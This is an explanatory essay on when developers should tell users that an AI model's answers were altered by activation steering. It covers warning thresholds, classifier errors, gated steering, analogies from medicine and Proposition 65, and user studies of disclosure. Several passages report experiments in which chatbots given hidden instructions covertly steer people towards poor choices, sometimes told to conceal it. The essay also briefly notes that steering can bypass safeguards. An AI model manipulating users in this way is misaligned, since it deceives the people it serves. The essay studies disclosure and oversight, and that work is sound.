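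The table applies the rule to four invented cases, with C set to 1.

| Case | p | L | Threshold | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpraise, in a product that steers every review of a weak story | 11% | 19 | 5% | Yes |
| Overpraise, in an app that never uses the vector | 0% | 19 | 5% | No |
| Less formal wording | 40% | 0.5 | 67% | No |
| Dangerous medical advice | 0.11% | 9,999 | 0.01% | Yes |

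The smallest effect above zero in the table warrants a warning, although the largest does not. Deciding against a warning means only that the drawbacks of showing it to users would outweigh the benefits. The result still belongs in the system card, and the legal tests of what is material are separate.

#### Which inputs are guesses

All three inputs are partly guesses. Developers can measure p, but only at the steering strengths they test, and p changes if they adjust the strength afterward. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the choice of strength in practice as ad hoc tuning. Estimating L requires comparing different kinds of harm, and L varies between readers. False praise does more harm to a writer who is about to pay for printing her novel than to one who writes for fun.

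It is sensible to check whether the decision stays the same with other guesses for L. If L is 9 instead of 19, the threshold rises to 10%, and if L is 99, it falls to 1%. The overpraise warning is warranted at all three thresholds. Vickers and colleagues recommend much the same for medical tests, judging them over a range of reasonable thresholds because patients differ in what they fear.

C is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how people react. *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings* (Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2019) divides the people who see a warning into four groups, by whether they heed it and whether they should. Suppose 1,000 writers see the overpraise warning, and heeding it means getting a second opinion or giving up on the tool. The gains and losses below are invented.

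| | Heed the warning | Ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 writers who should heed it | 60 gain 19 each | 40 lose 0.1 each |
| 900 writers who shouldn't | 50 lose 5 each | 850 lose 0.1 each |

The small losses are the annoyance to users who read the warning and carry on. The total is 1,140 − 4 − 250 − 85, a gain of 801. But if 250 of the 900 gave up useful feedback instead of 50, the total would be a loss of 179, even though the wording and the test results would be the same.

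People do overreact in this way. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration advised women who were or might become pregnant to avoid a few kinds of fish with high levels of mercury. Robinson and colleagues cite a study of shopping records in which the households at risk cut back on all fish, including the healthy kinds. The study estimated a loss of about $30 per household, compared with a gain of about $587 if they had switched to low-mercury fish as intended. Nobody has made a similar estimate for a steering warning.

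### Whether an answer deserves a notice

When a developer steers an answer, its own software adds the vector, so the software can record the steering and attach a notice without having to detect it. The notice "We steered this answer" will be true unless the software is faulty. If the developer steers all answers in the same way, it can tell users once in a policy statement, and repeating this under each answer would add no information.

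If the developer steers only some answers, a classifier often chooses which ones, and it can misjudge a request. Suppose that the developer wants to stop 300 of 1,000,000 requests (0.03%, the share of traffic that Anthropic expected Fable 5's hidden safeguard to affect). Suppose also that the classifier catches 95% of those 300 and that every flagged request gets a notice. The table shows the result if the classifier also flags 0.1% or 0.01% of the harmless requests.

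| | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 0.01% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True targets caught | 285 | 285 |
| True targets missed | 15 | 15 |
| Harmless requests flagged | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Total notices | About 1,285 | About 385 |
| Share of notices that are correct | 22% | 74% |

In the first case, the classifier correctly leaves 99.9% of harmless requests unflagged, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless requests outnumber the targets by more than 3,000 to 1. Catching every target would raise the share of correct notices only from 22% to 23%. To raise that share much further, the developer has to reduce false positives.

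"Correct" here means that the request was a true target. A notice that reads "We steered this answer because you are building a frontier model" would be wrong about 78% of the time. A developer with an imperfect classifier should instead write "We steered this answer because our classifier flagged your request," which would be true in all 1,285 cases and doesn't accuse the user of anything.

A low share of correct flags is a bad reason to withhold notices of steering, though it is sometimes a good reason to switch off an alarm. The 1,000 people with harmless requests have received altered answers for no good reason, and they can complain or go elsewhere only if they know. The notices wouldn't be very frequent either. At 1,285 per million requests, someone who sends 20 requests a day would see one about every 39 days. People whose work resembles the target would see far more, but they also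 have the most to gain from knowing.

### Steering that varies with the input

So far each answer has been either steered or not. Newer methods blur this line by adjusting the steering to the text. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a "gate", a number h between 0 and 1, to mix the original activation with the steered one:

new activation = (1 − h) × original + h × steered.

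Suppose the original activation is (3, 1) and full steering would change it to (6, 5). With h = 0.5 the result is (4.5, 3), and with h = 0.1 it is (3.3, 1.4). The software computes h separately for each token at each layer it steers, so one sentence of an answer can get strong steering and the next almost none.

The researchers trained the gate on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones, so that h would be high for text resembling the toxic set. Without steering, 25.5% of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to a set of provocative prompts were toxic. Within a fixed limit on damage to other performance, uniform steering with an ordinary difference vector reduced this to 13.7%, and adding the gate reduced it to 8.6%. CAST, an earlier method that simply switches steering on or off, would make notices much easier to define, but it reduced toxic answers only to 11.5%.

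In another experiment, the researchers steered a model away from the subject of bananas and gave it the opening "Once upon a time". The unsteered model wrote about an old man in a forest with two sons. With ungated steering, it produced text about computer code. With the gate, it wrote about an old man with many children. This last story has no bananas in it, and few readers would mind how it differs from the unsteered one, but steering was on and the text did change. The formula for this gate never gives exactly zero, so a notice saying "we steered this answer" would be strictly true of every answer the model writes.

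A gate can also misjudge the text. On 600 new comments, half of them toxic, gates for three models sorted between 76% and 80% correctly. Most real traffic isn't half toxic, and if 1% of comments were toxic and a gate correctly judged 80% of both toxic and non-toxic comments, only about 4% of the comments it treated as toxic would actually be toxic. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues made the training data useless by adding noise, the gate settled at around 0.5 and applied roughly half-strength steering to everything. So a developer who claims to steer only where necessary needs evidence about the gate as well as the vector.

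*Activation capping* is a different kind of unclear case. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction that separates a model's usual helpful character from other characters it can play. The researchers set a minimum for the amount of this direction in an activation, and raised the amount to that minimum only when it fell below. If the minimum is 3, an activation with 2.6 goes up by 0.4, one with 1 goes up by 2, and one with 3.5 stays the same. This reduced harmful answers to manipulative prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

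Here the software can identify exactly which tokens it changed. But the researchers set the minimum at about the average for the model's ordinary answers. If those answers are spread evenly around the average, about half fall below the minimum, so a notice for every intervention would appear in a large share of ordinary conversations.

The direction of steering can vary as well as its strength. *IDEEA* (2026) describes a method that picks one of several directions according to which group of earlier examples the text most resembles. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), the steering weakens as a prompt becomes less like the reference data and stops for the most unusual prompts. A warning about either method would have to cover a range of effects, since two users of the same product may get different vectors or none.

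For per-response notices, the most workable approach is to set the line by the effect on the answer. The developer can rerun a sample of requests without steering and have people judge how often the answers differ in a way that matters. Because a model's answers vary anyway, the developer should also compare pairs of unsteered answers and subtract that rate. The results might look like this (again, the figures are invented):

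| Average h over the answer | Answers that steering changed in a way that matters |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 15% |
| Above 0.8 | 40% |

With a threshold of 5%, answers with an average above 0.5 would carry a notice, and a policy statement would cover the rest. A long answer can have a low average even if one paragraph was heavily steered, so the highest value in any passage might be a better measure. Either way, the cutoff is partly arbitrary, and the developer should publish it. Otherwise users will assume that answers without a notice were not steered.

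### Thresholds in other fields

No developer or standards body seems to have published a numerical threshold for steering warnings, although one could exist in a little-noticed document. In a June statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic promised that users would see a fallback "every time it happens", which amounts to a threshold of zero for that one intervention. Regulators and hospitals have been deciding when to warn people for much longer, though not about steering.

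#### Side effects of medicines

The European Commission's guideline on product summaries, which drug companies write for doctors, sorts side effects into five bands:

| Band | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

*Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, from the Croatian medicines agency HALMED, gives the same bands. The bands describe how often a side effect occurs but don't determine whether it needs a warning. Under the Commission's guideline, companies list every side effect that the drug has at least a reasonable possibility of causing, however rare, with the most serious first in each band. They add a special warning only if the risk calls for a precaution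 or doctors need to be alerted to it.

Developers could adopt this split almost unchanged. The system card would list every effect found in testing, and the app would warn users only about effects they can act on or that are serious enough that they need to know.

The Commission's rule for missing evidence is also worth copying. Suppose doctors report a side effect that never appeared among 3,600 people in trials. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,200, so the company has to call the side effect "rare", the band for that worst case. If a user reported an insult after the invented developer had seen none in 300 steered answers, the worst case would be 1 in 100, and the developer would have to call insults "common" until it had run a larger test.

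The bands would need one change for steering. They should describe the difference between the rate with steering and the rate without it, and both rates should be stated alongside. The Commission bases the bands on the rate among people who took the drug, without subtracting the rate among those who didn't, though companies may state both. For steering, this would often mislead. If a model overpraises weak stories 12% of the time without steering and 12.5% with it, overpraise is "very common" in steered answers, but steering accounts for only half a percentage point.

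#### Proposition 65 and over-warning

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to any of several hundred chemicals linked to cancer or reproductive harm. Robinson and colleagues give the threshold for a cancer warning as a risk of 1 in 100,000 from exposure over a 70-year lifetime, and put the risk from smoking at more than 10,000 times that. Yet when researchers showed people in Illinois a cereal box with the Proposition 65 warning, 69% thought it indicated the same level of risk as the first American cigarette warning.

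Robinson and colleagues compare a warning system that doesn't distinguish large risks from small ones to an alarm that sounds "wolf or puppy". Puppies do sometimes bite, but people who hear the same alarm for both soon stop listening. The warning "This model contains features that can be steered" would have the same problem. It is probably true of every model, and it doesn't distinguish steering that changes a model's tone from steering that produces dangerous medical advice.

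Proposition 65 also shows how penalties can lead to over-warning. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from OEHHA, the state agency that runs the programme, each business decides whether its product needs a warning. Failing to warn can cost up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue. Suppose a business thinks a label costs it $25 a day in lost sales. Then C is 25 and L is 2,500, so the business should warn whenever it sees at least a 1% chance of losing in court. This calculation leaves out the confusion that the label causes shoppers. A law that punished AI developers only for missing warnings would give them the same incentive.

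Steptoe, a law firm critical of the scheme, says the standard wording confuses a hazard, which could cause harm at some level of exposure, with a risk, which is the likelihood of harm at the level people actually encounter. A feature warning has the same flaw if it describes what steering can do at high strength but not how the product uses it.

A warning that no shopper reads can still do good if it embarrasses the manufacturer into improving the product. Scientific American's *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They’re Quietly Dropping Them* reports on a study in which businesses changed their products to avoid the Proposition 65 label, which also benefited people in other states. The New Lede's *Postcard from California* (2025) cites research that found Californians generally less exposed to toxic chemicals than other Americans, but California has many other environmental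 rules, so Proposition 65 can't explain the whole difference. Similarly, a developer who has to publish that its humour setting halves exam scores may well fix the setting first. This works only if the developer can avoid the warning by improving the product, which a low enough threshold for warnings would make impossible.

#### Alarm fatigue

Hospital software alerts doctors when they prescribe drugs that may interact. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts, with a median of 87%. Doctors at one large hospital received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of these clinically insignificant, leaving about four that were significant. The hospital redesigned the system and cut alerts by 75%, to about 12 per admission. If it kept all the significant alerts,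 their share of the total would have risen from one in twelve to one in three.

Many overrides are good decisions, because doctors should dismiss insignificant alerts. But dismissing them can become a habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that doctors then miss true alerts as well. The evidence that frequent alerts cause this is weaker than the override rates suggest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who saw more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant than those who saw fewer than 10. But the study relied partly on self-reports and compared the nurses at a single time, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

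A common remedy is to rank the alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system with three levels, which stopped the questionable prescription after 96.9% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 1% of reminders. The levels also covered different problems, so the forcefulness of the intervention may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 1% figure is discouraging for a developer who expects a small grey label to change what users do.

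Unlike these drug alerts, which warn of harms that usually don't happen, a steering notice records something the developer has done. Readers can tire of true statements too, but one notice every 39 days is far less frequent than 48 alerts per hospital admission. Fatigue becomes a realistic worry if developers label every answer that a gate has slightly affected or that activation capping has changed. For those answers, it is better to keep the full record where users can look it up and interrupt them only when the effect passes the threshold.

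### Whether naming a harmful feature helps people misuse it

Telling users that certain features can be steered is dangerous. If a developer announces that steering can make its model stop refusing harmful requests, people who want to do this learn that it is possible and roughly where to look. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could use steering to censor content or bypass a model's safeguards, but argue that this is true of steering in general and that their gate adds no new harmful capability.

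The usual reply is that a developer can disclose the effect of steering without disclosing the vector. For example, the developer can write, "Steering for brevity also made this model easier to trick into unsafe answers." This warning gives users the information they need and omits the direction, the layer and the prompts that the developer used to build the vector.

How much withholding a steering vector protects anyone depends on who can steer the model. Outsiders could do little with a closed model's vector even if they had it. But a company that sells feature steering should block the named feature before publishing the warning, or its customers could steer that feature immediately. Withholding the vector achieves less with an open model, because anyone with the weights can build one in minutes.

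People with the weights may also have easier methods. *The Assistant Axis* reports that prompts asking the model to play a harmful character succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time on three open models, without any steering. Steering the models away from their usual character raised the rate only slightly. A warning that the models could be steered this way would have helped an attacker very little, though it might help more with a model that resists such prompts well.

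The cost rule can include misuse. If publishing a warning does expected harm M, whether or not a given reader needed the warning, then the developer should publish when

p > (C + M) ÷ (C + L).

With C = 1, L = 19 and M = 1, the threshold rises from 5% to 10%. The overpraise warning would still meet that threshold, and its M is close to zero. For a feature that disables refusals, M may be large enough to rule out a detailed public warning, especially if ordinary users could do little with the warning.

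If a warning leaves out the vector, the layer and the strength, outsiders can't check its claim about steering. A developer can give these details to an independent tester under a confidentiality agreement and publish the tester's result. The public warning can then say "at the strength we use in this product" in place of a number. Readers can't reproduce the test from that wording, but they can learn whether the result applies to the answers they get, which is what most of them want to know.

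## How users understand and respond to warnings

The calculation for the overpraise warning assumed that 60 of the 100 writers who should heed it would do so. To heed it, they must notice it, understand it and change what they do. If 90% notice it, 85% of those understand it, and 80% of those act on it, then 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 61% heed it, close to the assumed 60%. If the figure is 60% at each stage, only 22% heed it, and the total gain in that example falls from 801 to about 75. A warning also affects trust, and it can do harm if it makes readers doubt answers that nobody steered.

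Little of the evidence here comes from steering. In most of the experiments below, researchers gave a chatbot hidden instructions in its prompt instead. Users are in much the same position either way, because someone has changed the answer for a reason they can't see. The experiments are therefore fair evidence of whether people notice hidden influence and act on warnings about it, but weaker evidence of whether they would understand a notice about features and steering strengths, which few people have heard of.

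### What people notice when nobody tells them

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice that an AI adviser has a hidden aim. PNAS published the study in September 2026 under a different title. The researchers gave 233 people three scenarios each, either financial (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional (such as a fight with a close friend). Each scenario had one good option and three poor ones, such as a product that didn't exist or one that tied the buyer to a subscription. People rated the options, discussed them with an adviser, and rated them again.

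The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three advisers. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden aim, and its prompt assigned 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular poor option, 50 for either of the other poor options, and none for the best option. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a poor option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-aim adviser and 12.8% with the neutral one. For the financial scenarios, the preprint gives 61.4% and 28.3% in its results but 62.3% and 35.8% in its abstract, so the difference is either 33 or 27 percentage points. The list of tactics added little to the effect. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a blog post about the published version, reports shifts of up to 38 points in the financial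 scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. The effect is large in every analysis, though its size evidently depends on which one is used.

According to the same post, the hidden aims raised the odds of preferring a poor option by roughly 5 to 8 times. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported that people chose poor options "about five to eight times more often", which confuses odds with rates. Odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate. In the preprint's emotional scenarios, the odds rose 5-fold, from 0.15 to 0.73, while the rate rose 3.3-fold. In the financial scenarios, a fivefold increase from a rate of 28% would be impossible because it would exceed 100%. A developer who puts odds in a warning should expect readers to mistake them for rates.

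Most people still called the advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% said this about the neutral adviser, compared with 86.8% for the adviser with a hidden aim and 78.9% for the one that also had tactics. Sabour and colleagues describe these rates as comparable, but the 19-point drop suggests that some people sensed a problem. In the two hidden-aim groups, 13.2% and 28.9% of people, respectively, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, and more might have done so if asked.

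The experiment shows how much hidden influence can harm people who get no notice of it. It doesn't show that a notice would reduce the harm, because it compared different advisers and no participant received a notice. Testing this would require another group that talked to the same hidden-aim adviser and saw a notice about it. The published figures would be the same even if a notice made no difference to how often people moved to poor options. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so people may have thought less carefully than they would with their own money.

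Expertise doesn't seem to replace a notice either. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) gave 225 physicians anonymised cases from neurocritical care, a field they all worked in. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one promoting correct decisions and the other harmful ones. The rate of harmful decisions was 2% with the first set and 49% with the second. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the second set, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model's behaviour under it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic manipulation. The study is a new preprint, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

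The physicians could at least have caught a wrong answer, but some tasks have no wrong answer to catch. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin toss decided which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Steering that changes a model's tone or leanings would often leave no mistakes for users to find either, so they would depend entirely on the developer to tell them about it.

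### Warnings that changed little

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) included a group that received a warning. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle book to keep, and randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers told the warned group beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each of those books.

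| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias gets a score of zero.

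Instructions to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points. The warning lowered it by 5.7 points, about a sixth of that increase, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The standard errors that Salvi and colleagues report give a 95% interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. With roughly 400 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether the warning did nothing or removed more than a third of the increase, but it does rule out the warning having removed most of it.

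The detection scores help explain why. Without the warning, only 22.3% of people reported noticing any bias, though those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. The warning and labels doubled the detection score, but only to 35.1%, even though every sponsored book was labelled. The researchers suspect that people didn't connect the label with the chatbot's behaviour. They may have taken "Sponsored" only as a fact about the book, and not also as a reason to discount the chatbot's praise of it. Someone who reads "We steered this answer" could similarly take it as a technical detail with no bearing on the advice.

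Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar instead of the book, then explained the experiment and offered the choice again. After the explanation, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the warned group, almost exactly as much as in the other two groups with a persuasive chatbot. If the warned group had fully taken in the warning, they should have learned less from the explanation, and fewer of them should have changed their minds.

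Ignoring the labels was not necessarily a mistake, however. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the rest on average, and a reader who knowingly took one may have been happy with it. A better test would include a clearly worse option.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built such a test with two virtual index funds. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes the set-up. One provider charged a small commission on each contribution and 9% of the final sum, while the other charged three times the commission but only 3% of the final sum. Both funds tracked the same index, and for any given set of contributions one provider paid more whatever the index did. Some of the 3,700 participants could consult a chatbot instructed to promote one provider subtly and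 never admit it.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. The share was 87% when the chatbot promoted the better one and 34% when it promoted the worse one. In another version, the researchers introduced the chatbot as the assistant of the investor's bank and told investors that another participant, playing the bank, would earn money depending on which provider they chose. This disclosure made no measurable difference when the chatbot promoted the worse provider, as 35% still chose the better one.

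This result is discouraging, but the disclosure was weaker than a steering notice would be. Investors learned that the bank had an interest in their choice, but not that anyone had given the chatbot instructions or which provider it was promoting. Presenting the chatbot as their own bank's assistant may also have made some people trust it more, which could have hidden a small benefit from the disclosure. In a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg concludes that transparency about the use of AI is not enough and that providers should have to align their advice with customers' interests. The experiment supports the first conclusion for the disclosure it tested. Nobody has shown that investors would also ignore a notice that the bank had instructed the chatbot to recommend the provider that charges 9%.

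Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar result with software that suggests how to finish a sentence, with a built-in bias on issues such as the death penalty and fracking. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, more than 2,500 people took part, and their opinions moved towards the software's bias. Warning people beforehand didn't stop this, and neither did explaining the bias afterwards. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, notes that people are often unaware of the influence. The warnings may have failed because people who accept a suggestion make it part of their own essay, and may find it hard to discount an argument they have just made.

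In all three studies, the researchers told people about an influence but gave them no easy way to correct for it. A reader who learns that a chatbot promotes some books still doesn't know what it would have said about them otherwise. A developer that steers an answer can run the same request again without the vector, so it could put a button beside the notice to let users compare the steered and unsteered answers. This would suit steering for tone, caution or flattery, but not a safeguard against dangerous requests.

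### Whether people can predict a chatbot's behaviour

A feature warning describes what a model tends to do, so it adds little if people can already predict this. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) measured how well people predict a chatbot's traits, and whether showing them information from its activations changes what they do. They asked 80 adults in the United States to each write a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot. The chatbot ran on a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

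The researchers had built vectors for eight traits, including empathy, formality and sycophancy, from contrasting system prompts. Here they used the vectors only to read the model's activations, not to steer the model. They measured how much of each vector was present in the activation at the last token of the participant's prompt. They rescaled the result so that 1 was the highest score they could get from prompts designed to express the trait as strongly as possible.

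One group of 42 people saw these scores in a circular chart, with a wedge for each trait, before chatting. The other 38 people saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could then chat for ten minutes and go back to rewrite the prompt.

Before the chart appeared, all 80 people predicted their chatbot's traits on scales from 0 to 10. Karny and colleagues counted the two ends of each scale as separate traits, such as "honest" and "sycophantic", and dropped "toxic" because none of the prompts activated it. For 11 of the remaining 15 traits, the average prediction differed significantly from the average score. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Their largest error was underestimating how serious the chatbots would be. But predictions and scores were correlated for all 15 traits, so people had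 some idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait, even when they misjudged the amount.

Part of the error may come from the scale. A participant who rates her chatbot 8 out of 10 for empathy probably means that it will be very kind. Because the midpoint of 5 counts as zero, her rating converts to a score of about 0.6, which is 60% of the way to the most extreme prompt the researchers could produce. A chatbot with an ordinary prompt may score lower than that even if it is very kind. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings may have made people's predictions look too extreme.

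The scores are also only indirect measures of behaviour. To check them, the researchers had another model write prompts at five levels of each trait. The level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for five of the traits, including empathy, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination (inventing facts). A user who disagreed with the chart about hallucination might therefore have been right. A feature warning based on activations alone, without a count of the behaviour in the model's output, would have the same problem.

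#### What the chart changed

People liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But it had no detectable effect on what they did. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the two groups' final chatbots had similar traits. Those who saw it were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Participants didn't make a second set of predictions after seeing the chart, so the study can't show directly whether it improved their understanding.

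Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since almost any sensible prompt produces an acceptable supportive chatbot, and that people may need several sessions to learn how to use the chart. Both are plausible. The chart did give one participant a useful warning. It showed that honesty had low priority although the prompt had asked for honesty, and the chatbot then gave false information. The researchers also propose a standard label, like a nutrition label, which people could learn to read by seeing it on many chatbots.

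### Trust that moves for the wrong reasons

After the chat, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot slightly more than people who had not (5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7, p = 0.042). This is weak evidence that the chart raised trust, though Karny and colleagues present it as a significant effect. It was the only one of ten comparisons between the groups with a p-value below 0.05, and ten independent tests would produce at least one such result 40% of the time even if there were no real differences. The chart group also gave somewhat higher trust ratings before it saw the chart, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

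If the chart did increase people's trust in the chatbot, that added trust may not have been warranted. The chart often indicated that a chatbot was less honest and more sycophantic than its maker expected, which is a reason to trust it less. People may have trusted the chatbot more simply because they had seen its inner workings. A developer could exploit this by publishing impressive charts of a model's features that contain nothing users need to know.

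Disclosure can also lower trust in good advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a study in which people compared advice about moral dilemmas. Once they had seen that the AI's advice was of high quality, they preferred it in 53.7% of dilemmas when they didn't know its source and 47% when they did. The advice was equally good either way, so the label alone lowered the preference rate by almost 7 points. That label said only that an AI had written the advice. "We steered this answer" sounds more sinister and could well lower trust further.

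A notice about steering works if people trust the altered answers less when steering has made them worse, and continue to trust the rest. A change in overall trust is a poor measure of this. A notice that makes people doubt every answer has failed, even if surveys find that they have become more "critical" of AI.

### When users set the steering themselves

Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, did steer a model's activations, and let users see or control the strength. They recruited 14 people and gave them everyday tasks such as choosing jewellery for a friend or planning a holiday in Paris. Each task had a matching vector, such as one running from budget to luxury. People first stated their own preference, and then used four versions of a chatbot based on Gemma-2-9B:

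- **Prompt:** an ordinary chatbot with no steering.
- **Select:** a slider, with which users set the strength themselves between −100 and 100.
- **Calibrate:** users chose between pairs of answers, and the software worked out a strength from their choices.
- **Learn:** the software adjusted the strength according to whether the user's messages sounded dissatisfied, and displayed it with each answer.

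The table shows the correlation between the preferences people stated and those expressed in the chatbot's answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. It also shows how far the steering strength was from the stated preference on the scale from −100 to 100.

| Version | Correlation of answers with stated preference | Average error in strength |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.03 | No steering |
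| Select | 0.46 | 27.8 |
| Calibrate | 0.59 | 41.4 |
| Learn | 0.14 | 50.1 |

Steering helped on average, but these correlations are less certain than they look. Bo and colleagues treated each message as independent, although messages from the same person tend to be alike. People also always used the unsteered chatbot first, so practice may have improved the later results with steering.

People's ratings of the chatbots didn't closely match these results. The slider had the lowest error but was rated about the same as the unsteered chatbot. Only the Calibrate version was rated significantly higher, on satisfaction and on how well people expected it to remember their preferences. The researchers also compared each person's favourite steered version with the unsteered one and found large differences in every rating. That comparison favours steering because it uses the best of three ratings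 for steering but only one for the unsteered chatbot.

Of the designs in these studies, the Learn version comes closest to notifying users of real steering in each response. Its answers could include a line such as "35% budget". Some participants liked seeing how the model was adjusting to them. Another felt judged when the software inferred a preference she didn't have. One found the percentage overwhelming and said they ignored it. A participant also noted that a user and a chatbot may understand the same word on the slider differently.

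These comments suggest that an exact number can still be unclear, since users can't tell from "35% budget" what would be different at 0%. A pair of sample answers, like those in the Calibrate version, would probably explain it better. Several people also wanted to correct a wrong setting once they saw it, and a notice without a control would frustrate them. But the study can't show whether displaying the strength helped anyone, because no group used the same steering with the display hidden. These users also knew that the steering was meant to serve their own preferences, and people might be much less relaxed about steering that serves the developer.

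The TalkTuner dashboard (2024) was an earlier attempt to show activations to ordinary users. According to Karny and colleagues, it used probes to display what a model had inferred about the user's demographics, let the user change those inferences, and improved transparency and user experience. A steering notice would instead disclose what a developer did to an answer, but TalkTuner is still an early sign that people value being able to correct what they see.

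### A trial of steering notices

Researchers do not appear to have published a randomised trial of how users respond to a notice that a developer steered an answer, although one may exist, since the field is new and scattered. The protests over Fable 5 came from people who had read a policy statement, so they don't show how users would respond to such a notice.

A trial could use the overpraise example. Participants would judge 20 short stories as strong or weak with the help of an open model, and earn money for each verdict that matches the editors'. The researchers would choose the model's answers in advance so that everyone with the same steering saw the same ones. Five answers would come from the steered model. Three of these would overpraise a weak story and two would be sound, because steering doesn't always change the verdict. Of the 15 unsteered answers, 13 would be sound and two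 would contain ordinary mistakes. The researchers would randomly assign people to seven groups:

| Group | Steered answers | What people see |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | Nothing |
| Silent steering | 5 | Nothing |
| Policy statement | 5 | At the start: "We may steer some answers." |
| Bare notice | 5 | On each steered answer: "We steered this answer." |
| Full notice | 5 | "We steered this answer towards praise. About 6 in 10 answers steered this way praise a weak story too highly." |
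| Full notice with a button | 5 | The same, and a button that shows the unsteered answer |
| False notice | 0 | The bare notice on five sound, unsteered answers |

(The figure of 6 in 10 describes the answers chosen for this trial. A real notice would use the developer's own test results.)

Comparing silent steering with no steering would measure the harm, which is roughly what Sabour and colleagues did. Comparing the bare notice with silent steering would measure how much the notice helps. The false notice would show how much the words alone reduce trust in a good answer. Because the false notice deceives people, the researchers would need an ethics board's approval and would have to explain the deception afterwards.

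The trial should measure each stage separately, so that a failure has a known cause:

- **Noticing:** after the last story, can people pick out which answers carried a notice?
- **Understanding:** do they know that a notice doesn't mean the answer is wrong, and can they say which way the steering pushed?
- **Trust:** how likely do they think it is that each answer is right?
- **Behaviour:** what verdict do they give, and do they press the button?

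The check on unaffected answers matters most, because a trial that measured only responses to the overpraised stories could miss the harm a notice does elsewhere. Suppose people accept 60% of the three overpraising answers under silent steering and 40% with a bare notice, a much larger improvement than any of the warnings above achieved. The notice then prevents 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 mistakes per person. But suppose people also become warier of the chatbot and accept 75% of the 13 sound unsteered answers instead of 80%. That loses 13 × 0.05 = 0.65 correct verdicts per person, which already cancels the benefit. If they also reject more of the two sound steered answers, the notice does more harm than good.

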